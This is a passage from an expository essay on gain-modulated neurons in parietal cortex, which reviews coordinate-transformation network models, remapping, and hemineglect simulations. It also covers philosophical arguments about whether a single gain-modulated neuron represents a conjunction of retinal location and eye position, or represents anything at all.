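It also illustrates why decoding a signal is weak evidence that the brain uses it. The readout's weights show that it estimated the eye movement partly from the shift of the light across the retina, which works only if the light stays still. The weights also worked only for the saccade used in training, so the brain would need a different set for each saccade and a way to select the right one. Training would also require the true eye position, and it is unclear where the brain would get it. Stocks and Hamker therefore do not claim that the brain locates objects in this way.

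The model's readout could not recover where the eyes had pointed 200 ms earlier. *The Dorsal Visual System Predicts Future and Remembers Past Eye Position* (Morris, Bremmer and Krekelberg, 2016) had reported recovering this from real neurons with an equally simple readout. The model failed because the delays before its neurons updated varied at random from one simulated saccade to the next, so no neuron's activity was a reliable measure of how much time had passed. Stocks and Hamker predict that each neuron in the brain updates after its own fairly constant delay.

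They also predict that if an experimenter suppressed the corollary discharge, people or monkeys would no longer misplace most flashes that come just before a saccade, but would make large errors in the opposite direction for flashes during and after it. This experiment would test whether changing the signal affects behaviour, which neither recording nor decoding can do. The model does not establish why people misplace flashes when accurate information about eye position is available. Stocks and Hamker suggest that neurons using the old and the new eye position are active at the same time, so the brain briefly locates the flash in two reference frames.

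### Damage to one side of a basis-function network

People with damage to the right parietal cortex often fail to respond to things on their left, a condition called hemineglect. Patients usually show neglect in a mixture of reference frames, such as to the left of gaze and to the left of the trunk. If the brain had a separate map for each frame, damage to one map should cause neglect in only that frame.

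Pouget and Sejnowski, in *Lesion in a Basis Function Model of Parietal Cortex*, compared a damaged network with a 1993 experiment by Karnath and colleagues. Patients with neglect had to identify a stimulus to the left or right of the point they were looking at, first with the head straight and then with the head turned 15° to the right relative to the trunk. The head turn didn't change the stimuli's retinal locations, but it moved both 15° to the right relative to the trunk, so the left stimulus was now where the right stimulus had been. Patients identified the left stimulus better than before, but not as well as they had identified the right stimulus with the head straight. If neglect depended only on retinal location, they would not have improved at all. If it depended only on location relative to the trunk, they would have fully reached that earlier level.

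The network uses the basis functions described earlier, with either eye or head position setting the gain. Pouget and Sejnowski divided the units between two hemispheres. Each hemisphere has units for all combinations of stimulus location and eye or head position, but more of its units prefer stimuli and positions on the opposite side. After the right hemisphere is removed, the activity of the remaining population increases as a stimulus moves right on the retina and as the eyes or head turn right. The simulated patient is more likely to identify a stimulus that produces more activity.

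A simplified calculation shows how the mixture arises. Suppose a stimulus produces 50 units of activity, plus one for each degree it lies to the right on the retina and half a unit for each degree the head turns to the right. For stimuli 7.5° to either side of the point of gaze, the activity is:

| Head position | Left stimulus | Right stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 42.5 | 57.5 |
| 15° to the right | 50 | 65 |

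As in the patients, turning the head helps only partly, increasing activity for the left stimulus but not to 57.5. If each degree of head rotation added a full unit, activity would reach 57.5 and the neglect would depend only on location relative to the trunk. The mixture of retinal and trunk-centered neglect therefore depends on how steeply activity changes with head position compared with retinal location.

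The damaged network also reproduced an effect that seems to require a reference frame fixed to objects. In a 1993 experiment by Arguin and Bub, patients found a target faster when it was to the right of a group of distracting items than when it was to the left, even though its retinal location was the same. The network produces this effect without object-centred units because stimuli compete for selection, and items to the right of the target produce more activity than the target and delay its selection.

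This competition can also turn a gradual bias into a sharp boundary. When the task was to cross out every line on a page, the network crossed out those on the right half and ignored the rest, as patients do. It could still respond to a single stimulus on the left, but when several were present, it kept returning to the ones on the right before it reached the leftmost ones.

Pouget and Sejnowski count these results in favour of basis functions because they had not designed the theory to explain neglect. The support is limited, since the simplified calculation above only adds the effects of retinal location and head position. Neurons that added the two signals could not serve as basis functions, but they would produce the same mixture if they had the same biases. The patients' results are therefore evidence for gradual biases in both variables, but provide little evidence about whether neurons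 multiply them. Older theories of neglect already included a gradual bias across the visual field.

A large injury could also damage several separate maps at once. Pouget and Sejnowski object that the type of neglect should then depend on the task, since different movements would use different maps. Karnath and colleagues had found a similar mixture when patients moved their eyes to the target instead of identifying it. This is evidence against the brain having one map for each type of movement, but not against each task using several damaged maps.

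The explanation also depends on claims about the brain that were uncertain in 1997. Recordings had shown that parietal neurons favour the opposite side of the visual field, but researchers had found a similar bias for eye position only in other areas. It was also unclear whether the region usually damaged in patients corresponds to the monkey areas where Andersen and others had found gain fields.

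### Receptive fields that move part of the way

The hidden units in the two-way network of Deneve and colleagues receive signals from both an eye-centred layer and a head-centred one. As a result, their receptive fields shift part of the way with the eyes, as many in the parietal cortex do.

A hidden unit might prefer a light straight ahead when the eyes point straight ahead. If the eyes then turn 10° to the right, its input from the eye-centred layer is strongest for a light 10° to the right of the head, but its input from the head-centred layer is still strongest for a light straight ahead. If the two inputs are equally strong bell-shaped curves with a σ of 18°, their sum has a single peak halfway between, at 5°. If the eye-centred input is twice as strong, the peak is at about 6.8°. This is close to the average shift that Yang and colleagues measured in LIP, which was 68% of the eye movement,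 although the theory does not specify in advance how strong each input should be.

A network without such connections may not produce shifting fields. *From statistical regularities in multisensory inputs to peripersonal space representation* describes a two-layer network whose units apply a sigmoid to the sum of a visual signal and a signal about hand position. Changing the hand position raises or lowers a unit's response to every visual location, so the location of its peak response stays the same. The same argument applies to the hidden units of the Zipser-Andersen network, which suggests that a shifting field requires feedback or another layer.

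Partly shifting fields may also have a source other than feedback from a head-centred layer. *Learning Multisensory Integration and Coordinate Transformation via Density Estimation* describes a network that learns the statistical structure of its inputs without being trained to change coordinates. Some of its units have eye-centred fields, some have body-centred fields, and some have fields that shift part of the way with the eyes. A few have fields that shift in the opposite direction to the eyes.

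Üstün (2016), in *A Sensorimotor Model for Computing Intended Reach Trajectories*, offers an explanation specific to reaching. In this model, the parietal cortex computes the path of the hand as well as the location of the target. If *T* is the target's location and *H* the hand's starting location, both relative to gaze, the planned location of the hand at time *t* is

*T* − *ψ*(*t*)(*T* − *H*)

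where *ψ* falls smoothly from 1 at the start of the reach to 0 at the end. If the target is 20° to the right of gaze and the hand starts 10° to the left, the hand should be 5° to the right when *ψ* is one half.

To compute this path, the model uses one layer of basis functions that combine *T* with *H*, and a second layer that combines *T* with the remaining movement, *ψ*(*T* − *H*). The second layer depends on the target's location relative to both the eye and the hand, so its units appear to use an intermediate reference frame. As the reach proceeds, the remaining movement shrinks to zero, until the units depend only on the target's location relative to gaze. Üstün cites recordings from the posterior parietal cortex that show such a shift towards eye-centred coordinates during reaches, which the two-way network does not obviously predict. According to Üstün, the two-way network's predictions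 about how the different kinds of neuron are arranged across the cortex also conflict with recent recordings.

The reaching model has a narrower scope, though. Intermediate fields also occur in areas such as LIP and VIP and in the superior colliculus, where experimenters usually study eye movements or sensory signals, so the model would need a counterpart for those. Üstün also reports that studies of reach-related neurons have made random noise an unlikely explanation. Since at least three kinds of network can produce partially shifting fields, finding them in the brain does not show which computation the brain performs. Recordings that follow the fields during a movement are more informative, because the explanations make different predictions.

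### Remapping as an alternative

In the main rival account, the brain keeps track of targets without using eye position. In 1992 Duhamel, Colby and Goldberg reported that some LIP neurons respond, shortly before a saccade, to lights where their receptive field will be after it. Neuroscientists call this remapping. The brain could use it to update the location of a remembered target by subtracting the planned movement. If a target is 10° to the right of gaze and the eyes are about to move 20° to the right, the target will be at 10° − 20° = −10°, or 10° to the left. The calculation stays in eye-centred coordinates.

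The evidence that the brain depends on the signals behind remapping is more direct than most of the evidence for gain fields. *Neural Network Evidence for the Coupling of Presaccadic Visual Remapping* (Rao, San Juan and colleagues, 2016) describes a pathway that carries corollary discharge from the superior colliculus through the thalamus to the frontal eye fields. Inactivating this pathway in monkeys disrupts remapping in the frontal eye fields and impairs their ability to perceive a stable scene. But it also deprives the frontal eye fields of information about the coming saccade, so the loss of remapping may not be what causes the impairment.

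Remapping may also explain the errors in locating flashes that Morris and colleagues attributed to a slow eye-position signal. *A circuit model for transsaccadic space updating and mislocalization* (Wang, Tsien and colleagues, 2025) addresses these errors with a model of remapping in LIP and the frontal eye fields. If remapping can produce the errors, their resemblance to the neural eye-position signal is weaker evidence that the brain uses that signal.

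Remapping cannot replace gain fields altogether, because a remapped location is still relative to gaze. To reach for the target, the brain must also take eye position into account, and the signals for retinal location and eye position must change together. In the example, if the eyes start straight ahead, the target is 10° to the right of the head. The two signals add up to 10° both before the saccade (10° + 0°) and after it (−10° + 20°). If the eye-position signal updates first, the sum is briefly 30°. If remapping happens first and the eye-position signal lags by 150 ms, the sum is −10° during that time.

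Rao and colleagues found that a network can learn to coordinate remapping with eye-position signals. The network used images from a camera that made simulated saccades to point a robot's arm at a ball. The camera's signal took 70 ms to reach the part of the network that stood for the frontal eye fields. As training reduced the pointing errors, units in that part began to remap, and the timing matched the updating of eye position. The result shows that remapping and eye-position signals can complement each other, but not that the brain needs both. Rao and colleagues had already trained the network to add eye position to visual location and fixed those connections.

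Temporarily silencing LIP in one hemisphere can help distinguish the two accounts. In one task, a monkey remembers the location of a flash, looks at a second light that is still visible and then looks at the remembered location. A mechanism that subtracts eye movements should fail when the first saccade goes towards the side of space opposite the silenced hemisphere, whereas one that uses eye position should fail when that saccade ends on that side, whichever way the eyes moved. Two monkeys started the second saccade later and made more errors mainly when the first had ended on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere. For a given end point, the direction of the first saccade made much less difference.

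This is evidence that the brain uses eye-position information in LIP, but silencing the area removes every signal there, so the result doesn't show that the brain uses gain fields in particular. The monkeys also had to look at the visible light for 400 or 600 ms before the second saccade, which would have given even slow gain fields time to update.

Van Grootel, Van der Willigen and Van Opstal (2012), in *Experimental Test of Spatial Updating Models for Monkey Eye-Head Gaze Shifts*, made the timing much harder by flashing a second target at an unpredictable moment while monkeys were turning their head and eyes towards a first target in the dark. Suppose the whole movement is 20° to the right, and a light flashes 10° to the right of gaze when the monkey has completed 12° of it. The light is 22° from where gaze started, so the next movement should be 2° to the right. Subtracting the full planned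 movement gives 10° − 20°, or 10° to the left, which is wrong by the 12° that the monkey had covered before the flash.

The monkeys looked at the second target accurately, which rules out updating by the planned movement alone. They also turned their heads towards the target, which requires knowing where the eyes point in the head. Partly for this reason, Van Grootel and colleagues conclude that the brain has continuous access to accurate eye and head positions. They did not record from neurons, so these position signals could come from outside the parietal cortex. If the gain fields in LIP are as slow as Xu and colleagues found, they cannot be the source.

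## The case that a unit represents a conjunction

Even if the brain uses gain fields to change coordinates, what a single gain-modulated neuron represents is a separate question. On the conjunctive reading, the neuron's content combines a fact about the retina with a fact about the eyes. The argument for this reading has three premises:

1. The neuron responds most when a light falls on one part of the retina and the eyes point far enough in one direction.
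2. A neuron that multiplies two signals behaves like a graded version of the logical operation AND, whose output is true only when both inputs are true.
3. A neuron represents whatever it responds to most strongly.

If all three hold, the neuron represents the combination of the two conditions. Some neuroscientists use this language. Wilber, Clark and colleagues, in *Interaction of egocentric and world-centered reference frames*, suggest that a rat could represent a heading relative to landmarks with neurons that "encode the conjunction" of a landmark's bearing from the animal and its head direction.

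### A graded AND

The recordings from area 7a and LIP support the first premise for many neurons. The second premise can be tested with a unit from Pouget and Sejnowski's simulation that prefers stimuli at the point of gaze and reaches half its maximum gain when the eyes look straight ahead (*r*ᵢ = 0°, *e*ᵢ = 0°, *σ* = 18°, *T* = 8°). The last column gives the response of a unit that averages the visual signal and the gain instead of multiplying them.

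| Light relative to gaze | Eye position | Light relative to head | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 20° right | 20° right | 92% | 96% |
| 0° | 20° left | 20° left | 8% | 54% |
| 40° right | 20° right | 60° right | 8% | 50% |
| 40° right | 20° left | 20° right | 1% | 8% |

The product of the two inputs is high only when both conditions hold, while their average is about half its maximum when only one does. Adding the inputs and then applying a suitable threshold would also give a high output only when both conditions hold.

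Kay and Phillips (2018), in *Contrasting information theoretic decompositions of modulatory and arithmetic interactions*, offer a way to measure how far a unit's output depends on a combination of inputs. They divide the information that the output carries about two inputs into parts. One part, called synergy, is available only from both inputs together. In their first simulation, a multiplying unit transmitted mostly synergy. But its inputs could be positive or negative, and the sign of their product can't be determined from either input alone. The two factors in a gain field are never negative, and when Kay and Phillips used inputs that were almost always positive and strongly correlated, the multiplying unit transmitted mainly information that either input could supply.

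They also describe an alternative, contextual modulation, in which one signal drives the unit and the other only strengthens or weakens the response. For example, an ambiguous figure looks like a B between A and C and like a 13 between 12 and 14, but the neighbouring characters alone do not make anyone see a B or a 13. If gain fields worked this way, a parietal neuron would represent only where the light falls on the retina. Eye position would change the strength of the response but should have no effect without a light. However, in more than half of the gain-modulated cells in the counts given earlier, eye position changed the background firing rate without any test light. Contextual modulation therefore fits at most the cells whose background rate stays steady.

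### A pair of facts or a place

Parietal neurons are often described instead as representing a place relative to the head. Chang simulates a neuron whose response rises by one spike per second for each degree the eyes turn to the right, and concludes that its responses "can be read out in a head-centered frame of reference". According to Pouget and Sejnowski, Zipser and Andersen assume that the cortex represents the target's position in intermediate frames such as the head-centered one.

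The two contents are accurate under different conditions. "A light 20° to the right of the head" is true in the first and last rows of the table, but "a light at the point of gaze and eyes 20° to the right" is true only in the first. Errors in the brain can also make one content false and leave the other true. If the retinal signal is 5° too far to the right and the eye-position signal is 5° too far to the left, the errors cancel. A state that represents the place is then accurate, but a state that represents the pair is wrong about both parts.

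Evidence that parietal neurons help locate targets therefore does not by itself support the conjunctive reading. But the place reading is less plausible for a single unit, because the unit in the table responds at 92% of its maximum to one light 20° to the right of the head and at 1% to another light in the same place.

### One firing rate, many pairs

The third premise reflects common practice. Eliasmith, in *Computational neuroscience*, notes that neuroscientists generally say a neuron represents the property shared by the stimuli that make it fire fastest. On this basis, they have described cells in the visual cortex as representing edges or faces. Eliasmith objects that the practice assumes, without argument, that single neurons carry content and that the cause of a response determines what the response means.

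For a gain-modulated unit, the difficulty appears as soon as it fires below its maximum. The unit in the table reaches half its maximum rate in all of these situations:

| Eye position | Light relative to gaze | Light relative to head |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 8° right | 15.7° left or 15.7° right | 7.7° left or 23.7° right |
| 16° right | 19.2° left or 19.2° right | 3.2° left or 35.2° right |
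| 40° right | 21.1° left or 21.1° right | 18.9° right or 61.1° right |

The pairs form a continuous curve. If the eyes stay within 40° of straight ahead, the light could be anywhere from about 8° to the left of the head to 61° to the right.

Philosophers call the general form of this difficulty the disjunction problem. If a state represents whatever causes it, a state that either A or B can cause represents "A or B". It is correct whichever is present, so it seems unable to misrepresent. The parietal unit could represent at least three things: the best pair, the whole curve of pairs, or a probability for each pair.

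By the third premise, a unit represents the pair of retinal location and eye position that it responds to most, but a sigmoid gain has no peak. The firing rate keeps rising slightly as the eyes turn further right, so the best pair lies at the limit of eye movement. The model neurons in *Recovering stimulus locations using populations of eye-position modulated neurons* likewise fire most at extreme gaze angles. In Pouget and Sejnowski's simulation, 11 units share each preferred retinal location and differ only in the eye position *e*ᵢ at which their gain rises. All 11 respond most to the same pair, so by the third premise they have the same content, although they contribute differently to the output. A defender could say that each unit represents "light here and eyes to the right of *e*ᵢ", but that content comes from the middle of the gain curve, not from the strongest response.

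The second candidate makes the unit's content a long list of alternatives. This seems reasonable for an example in Artiga and Sebastián's *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*. Different mixtures of wavelengths can affect the eye's three types of cone cell identically, and Artiga and Sebastián think a neuron in the visual cortex that responds to two such mixtures represents "one or the other". An animal can't tell the two mixtures apart by sight and can usually treat them alike. But when the eyes point 8° to the right, the unit fires at half its maximum rate for lights at two positions about 31° apart, and the animal has to reach in different directions for them.

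The third candidate depends on how often each pair occurs. Suppose an experimenter shows the first pair in the table on half the trials and each of the two pairs in the second row on a quarter. The half-maximum rate then means a 50% chance of a light straight ahead. A different schedule would change the probabilities, and therefore the content, even if the neuron stayed the same.

### Content as the strongest statistical dependence

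Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, offers a more careful version of the third premise. It concerns the neuron's whole pattern of responses and not only its strongest one. The content depends on the set of causes with which the responses have the highest statistical dependence across all stimulus conditions. A standard measure of this dependence is mutual information:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

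Here *X* might be a feature of the world and *Y* the neuron's response. The result is zero if they are independent.

The theory allows for error because it separates a response's content from what the response refers to on a given occasion. H1, a neuron in the blowfly, responds to horizontal motion, but a rapid series of flashes can also make it fire when nothing moves. Across all conditions, the firing depends most on velocity, so the content of a response is that something is moving at a certain velocity. When the flashes make H1 fire, the firing depends most on them, so the response refers to the flashes and misrepresents them as movement.

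Applied to the parietal unit, the theory gives the conjunctive reading its best support. Suppose the four situations in the first table are equally common, and count the unit as active only when it exceeds half its maximum rate. It is then active in one situation out of four, and its activity carries the following information:

| Candidate content | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| Retinal location of the light | 0.31 bits |
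| Eye position | 0.31 bits |
| Location relative to the head | 0.31 bits |
| Retinal location and eye position together | 0.81 bits |

The pair of conditions shares 0.81 bits with the unit's activity, far more than either condition alone. Whether both conditions hold also shares 0.81 bits with it. The same tie occurs with graded rates. The rate depends on the pair only through the product, so the disjunctive content (which curve of equal-rate pairs the situation lies on) is exactly as informative about the rate as the conjunctive content (which pair it is).

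Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, defends a similar theory and accepts such ties. When several items share the maximum, all of them belong to what Heemskerk calls the "content profile". Artiga and Sebastián discuss another proposal, by the philosopher Robert Rupert, which allows a disjunctive content if a few kinds of thing cause the state about equally often and everything else causes it much less often. A gain field has no such gap between frequent and infrequent causes, because its response falls off smoothly.

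The ranking in the table also depends on the choice of situations. If the fourth never occurs and the other three are equally common, each head-centred location occurs with only one pair. Location relative to the head and the pair then both carry 0.92 bits, so the place reading is as good as the conjunctive one. Artiga and Sebastián raise a related objection using the example of predators that avoid both bees and the harmless flies that mimic them. If the flies outnumber the bees, the predator's brain state may track flies better than bees, although avoiding the insects makes sense only if the state represents something dangerous. They find it implausible that killing some bees could change what the state represents.

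Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, replies to worries of this kind by comparing conditional probabilities instead of raw correlations, and by assuming a neutral context that favours none of the candidates. Usher had set out the theory in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). In Artiga and Sebastián's summary, a state *R* represents *S* if two conditions hold:

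*P*(*R* | *S*) > *P*(*R* | *S*′) for every other candidate *S*′

*P*(*S* | *R*) > *P*(*S* | *R*′) for every other state *R*′

The first condition makes the content depend less on how common each candidate is, but for a gain-modulated unit it again selects the best pair. The second condition then excludes most units. If the eyes are equally likely to point anywhere between 40° left and 40° right, and each unit's activity is its chance of firing in a brief interval, then with the light at the preferred location, a spike from the unit with its midpoint straight ahead doubles the probability that the eyes point 40° right. A spike from the unit with its midpoint at 40° multiplies that probability by about seven. Of the 11 units with the same preferred retinal location, only the one with its midpoint at 40° meets both conditions, so the other ten represent nothing.

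Artiga and Sebastián object more generally that the second condition prevents two states from having the same content. For example, visual and auditory neurons could not both represent the same object's path, because one group would almost always indicate it at least slightly better.

Another problem is that a neuron usually depends more closely on the signals that reach it than on the things those signals are about. If the eye-position signal in LIP arrives 150 ms late, the unit's firing follows the signal and not the eyes. On this theory, the unit would then represent a pair of neural signals. Eliasmith proposes excluding causes linked to the neural state by an internal computation. Artiga and Sebastián answer that this excludes too much, because some neural states represent other states of the brain or body. They also suspect that the proposal is circular, since many theorists define computations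 in terms of representations.

### Peaked gain fields

Some of these difficulties arise because a sigmoid has no best eye position. A unit with a bell-shaped gain has one, so it is closer to an AND with two definite conditions. Most of the gain-modulated cells in the V6A experiment that Navarro and colleagues review had bell-shaped gain fields. However, the experimenters always presented the stimulus where the monkey was looking, so the result does not show how the gain combines with retinal location. Many gain fields in LIP and area 7a are also nonplanar, but this does not show that they have a peak, because a sigmoid is nonplanar too.

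A peaked gain gives the conjunctive reading a definite best pair, but it doesn't remove the equal-rate problem, because most firing rates still fit many pairs. Suppose the gain is a Gaussian with a *σ* of 18°, like the receptive field, and both prefer 0°. The pairs that produce half the maximum rate form a circle around the best pair, and they include lights from 30° to the left of the head to 30° to the right. Even at 90% of the maximum, the light could be up to about 12° to either side.

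A neuron's strongest response may not even be its most informative one. In *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, Butts and Goldman (2006) calculated how much a neuron's response to each stimulus reduces uncertainty about which stimulus is present. With little noise, a simulated neuron with a bell-shaped tuning curve was most informative for stimuli 37° to either side of its preferred one, close to where the curve is steepest. With four times as much noise, it was most informative for the preferred stimulus. They also calculated that neurons in the primary visual cortex were most informative for the preferred stimulus at average firing rates, but for stimuli on the slopes of the curve at three times that rate. If a neuron represents what it encodes best, what it represents could therefore change with the amount of noise.

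### Conjunctions of more than two conditions

A parietal neuron's activity may also depend on far more than two variables. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, treat gain fields as an early example of mixed selectivity, in which one neuron combines several variables nonlinearly. They review recent recordings from the parietal cortex of several species. When rats judged the rate of flashes or clicks, few neurons responded only to the animal's choice or only to the type of stimulus. In monkeys, LIP neurons combined information that was relevant to a decision with information that was not. V6A neurons combined the target's location with the stage of the task and did not fall into clear categories.

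Recordings from a paralysed patient were a partial exception. Hand and shoulder movements activated different groups of neurons in the anterior intraparietal area. Within each group, neurons had random mixtures of selectivity for the side of the body and for whether the patient imagined or attempted the movement.

An experimenter who varies only two things can find a conjunction of at most two conditions. Vaccari and colleagues warn that a neuron that appears to respond to a single feature may need more testing, and the same applies to one that appears to respond to a pair. "Stimulus here and eyes pointing there" could be part of a longer condition that also includes the head, the hand and the task. In Andersen and Mountcastle's recordings, few neurons showed an effect of gaze direction when the monkey had no task.

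Vaccari and colleagues also caution that "feature" has no precise definition. Neuroscientists usually describe a neuron with a round, bell-shaped receptive field as selective for a single feature, location. But a two-dimensional Gaussian is the product of a horizontal Gaussian and a vertical one, so by the second premise the neuron is also a graded AND of a particular horizontal position and a particular vertical position. Whether a unit seems to represent a conjunction therefore depends partly on which variables the experimenter starts with.

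### Content fixed by a readout

Another reply is based on how later stages use the neuron's activity. Eliasmith holds that fully defining a representation requires both an encoding, which turns some quantity into spikes, and a decoding, which recovers a quantity from them with a weighted sum. One set of weights could estimate an object's position from activity in LIP, and another could use the same activity to estimate where the object would be if it moved 5° to the right.

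If the readout determines a single unit's content, that unit can have two contents at once. Take the unit that prefers a light at the point of gaze and has its gain midpoint 8° to the right. The head-centred readout described earlier can give this unit a negative weight, so its firing counts against a light straight ahead of the head.

A second readout could add the activities of all 11 units with a midpoint of 8°. Their receptive fields cover the retina evenly, so the total depends almost entirely on eye position and varies by only about 2% with the light's location, for any light within 30° of gaze. For this readout, the same spikes are evidence that the eyes point to the right but provide almost no information about where the light is, so it doesn't extract the conjunction either.

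If the unit had both contents, it would gain another each time the animal learned a movement that needed a new readout, even though its own responses stayed the same.

Eliasmith distinguishes the decoding that recovers what the neurons encoded from decodings that compute something further. This distinction singles out one content only if we have already decided whether the neurons encode a pair, a place or something else. Eliasmith also does not require the decoding to happen inside the animal, so the relevant readout could be one that no part of the brain performs. Even an ideal decoder could not recover the pair from one unit's firing rate, because every pair on the curve produces the same rate. It would need other units whose curves cross this unit's curve, and the content it recovered would depend on all the units together.

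## The case that a single unit represents nothing

Knowing which conditions a neuron's firing depends on can help identify what it represents, but only if it represents something. Ramsey (2007), in *Tacit representation and its problems*, a chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, argues that much of cognitive science takes representation for granted. There may be good reason for a theory to include a structure that relays an effect from one place to another, but calling the relay a representation adds nothing to the explanation. If a gain-modulated neuron is only a relay, then it represents nothing.

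### The job description challenge

Ramsey's "job description challenge" requires anyone who calls an internal state a representation to show that it functions as one, and not only as a link in a causal chain. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, illustrates the challenge with a kidney. Suppose a physiologist says that kidneys use representations to filter blood, then describes the hormones and filtering units involved. A listener could accept the whole description and still ask what makes any of it representational.

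According to Morgan, Ramsey takes three features from the everyday idea of a representation:

1. It is about something.
2. It can misrepresent.
3. What it is about is relevant to what it causes.

Maps and words have these features because people interpret them. A theory of the brain has to explain the features without an inner interpreter, since the interpreter would need representations of its own. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, notes that Ramsey's argument depends mostly on the third feature.

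It is hard to say when a single parietal unit misrepresents something. Suppose a light falls at the unit's preferred retinal location and the eyes point 8° to the right, the midpoint of its gain curve. The unit should be at half its maximum activity. If the eye-position signal wrongly indicates 18°, the unit's activity rises to 78% of its maximum, given the *T* of 8° from Pouget and Sejnowski's simulation. A causal description explains the higher activity and its effect on the readout, but calling it a mistake requires first deciding what the activity is supposed to indicate. The error in the reach is easier to identify because the hand misses the light.

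Ramsey separates this challenge from the question of how a representation gets its particular content. Theories such as Eliasmith's and Usher's address the second question, so a neuron's activity could depend statistically on one thing more strongly than on anything else and the neuron could still fail the challenge.

Ramsey finds four notions of representation in cognitive science and accepts two of them. *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, a review by the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, lists all four:

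| Notion | A state represents something if | Ramsey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output | It is the input or output of a step in a calculation about some subject | Genuine |
| Structural | It belongs to an internal model whose structure matches something outside | Genuine |
| Receptor | It responds reliably to a condition, and the system uses it for that reason | Not genuine |
| Tacit | It disposes the system to act as if it had some information that no separate state carries | Not genuine |

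### Why a reliable response may not be enough

A gain-modulated neuron most obviously fits the receptor notion of representation, on which a state represents what reliably causes it, since neuroscientists describe the neuron by the conditions that reliably make it fire. But a reliable response is not enough for representation, because thunder reliably follows lightning without representing it. The philosopher Fred Dretske therefore added the condition that the system must have incorporated the state because of what the state responds to.

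The units in Pouget and Sejnowski's model seem to meet this condition, because training sets each unit's influence on the output according to how that unit responds to retinal location and eye position.

Ramsey argues that Dretske's condition is still too weak, using the firing pin of a gun as a counterexample. Pulling the trigger reliably moves the pin, and the designer put the pin there for that reason. But nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger, since the causal connection explains everything the pin does.

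The fact that a neuron behaves like a graded AND is not enough to support the conjunctive reading, because something can respond to a combination of conditions without representing it. Some pistols fire only if the shooter squeezes a lever in the grip while pulling the trigger, but the firing pin does not represent that combination. The same is true when the response is a graded product. If one tinted window lets through 50% of the light and another behind it lets through 40%, 20% gets through both, but that dim light does not represent the pair of windows.

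Piccinini and Sprevak defend the receptor notion against Ramsey. Piccinini thinks something like it is probably the best foundation for a full theory of representation, and that the two notions Ramsey accepts are too weak without it. Sprevak argues that Ramsey expects one relation both to determine a state's content and to make the state a representation. A reliable response might determine the content, while the state counts as a representation because it helps explain the animal's success. For example, scientists explain how an animal deals successfully with edges partly by assuming that activity in its visual cortex represents them.

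Sprevak's reply works better for a population of parietal neurons than for a single neuron. The success to be explained is the animal's ability to reach accurately wherever its eyes point. A single neuron's firing rate is consistent with so many combinations of retinal location and eye position that an arm guided by it alone would usually miss. The neuron does contribute to accurate reaching, but that isn't enough to make it a representation, since muscles and blood vessels contribute too and nobody calls them representations.

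*Representation Re-construed* defends the way scientists talk by adding a background condition. It proposes that they ascribe representations only to systems they see as organisms, meaning systems that have goals and internal mechanisms that produce behaviour promoting those goals. A state in such a system represents a condition if the condition reliably causes the state and the state is part of a mechanism for behaviour. This excludes the firing pin, because people do not normally think of guns as having goals. A monkey clearly qualifies, while Herbert, a robot that wandered around a laboratory collecting soda cans, is a borderline case.

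The animal's goals also help determine what a cell represents. A cell in a frog's brain may respond equally to a fly and a small pellet, but scientists say that it represents an insect because the frog can eat insects. For a parietal neuron, the two parts of this proposal conflict. The goal of reaching favours the target's location relative to the head or body, but the neuron can respond very differently to two lights at the same place relative to the head.

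The proposal is also explicitly about when scientists ascribe representations, and they could be wrong to do so even if the proposal is right. It shows that neuroscientists can call a parietal neuron a representation without having to say the same of a firing pin, but it doesn't show that the neuron is a representation.

### One firing rate as a map

Ramsey accepts structural representations because they can stand in for something else. A person can plan a route on a map because distances on the map match distances on the ground, and a brain might use an internal model in the same way. Morgan considers the psychologist Randy Gallistel's account the most plausible version of this idea. Gallistel's account has three conditions: relations within an internal system must match relations in an outside system, causal connections must maintain the match, and the internal system must be able to guide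 behaviour towards the outside one.

The signal for eye position may meet these conditions. Morgan describes Oron Shagrir's argument about a network model of eye control whose activity can settle at any point along a line. The point where it settles corresponds to eye position, so the arrangement of the network's possible states mirrors that of eye positions. If gain-modulated neurons receive their eye-position signal from such a network, they could represent nothing themselves and only relay the effects of a network that does.

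A gain-modulated unit can also mirror eye position, but only while the light stays at one place on the retina. The further the eyes turn in the unit's preferred direction, the more strongly it responds, so the order of the responses matches the order of the eye positions. If the light moves to another part of the retina, the response changes even though the eyes stay still. The unit's activity alone therefore maps neither eye position nor the target's location.

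Morgan argues that Ramsey's distinction between receptors and structural representations fails, because anything that is one is also the other. The states of a graded receptor have the same order as the values it tracks, and an on-off receptor is the simplest case of this. On this view a parietal unit counts as a structural representation, since its activity always mirrors at least the size of the product of visual signal and gain, and the readout uses that activity.

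This reply makes it harder for Ramsey to reject receptors while accepting maps, but it gives little support to the conjunctive reading. Morgan points out that structural representations also occur in plants, whose internal clocks track the cycle of day and night, and concludes that neither they nor receptors capture what is distinctive about mental representation, such as the ability to remember or imagine something absent. If the parietal unit represents something only in the sense that a plant's clock does, calling it a representation does little to explain how the brain locates objects.

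Structural accounts of representation also have problems. Sprevak points out that the letters of a car's registration can share a structure with the letters of a dog's name without either representing the other. Ramsey answers that the capacity a scientist wants to explain determines what the model represents. Morgan objects that this would mean a rat's internal map had no definite content until someone studied rats. Lee and Calder, in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, argue that structural accounts can overcome the objections to them.

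According to Morgan, Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez (2009) also reply to Ramsey, accepting that structure matters but finding it in whole layers of neurons. Once a network has learned to sort things into categories, similar things tend to produce similar patterns of activity across its hidden units, so distances between patterns match relations among the things. Morgan suspects that Ramsey would call this structure merely latent in the network. Morgan answers that a model has to work like its target but need not look like it. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, was a machine of pulleys and levers that looked nothing like the tide.

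Even if this answer succeeds, the structure is in the distances between patterns across many units. A single unit contributes only one number to each pattern, and a gain-modulated unit can produce the same number in very different situations.

### Know-how in the connections

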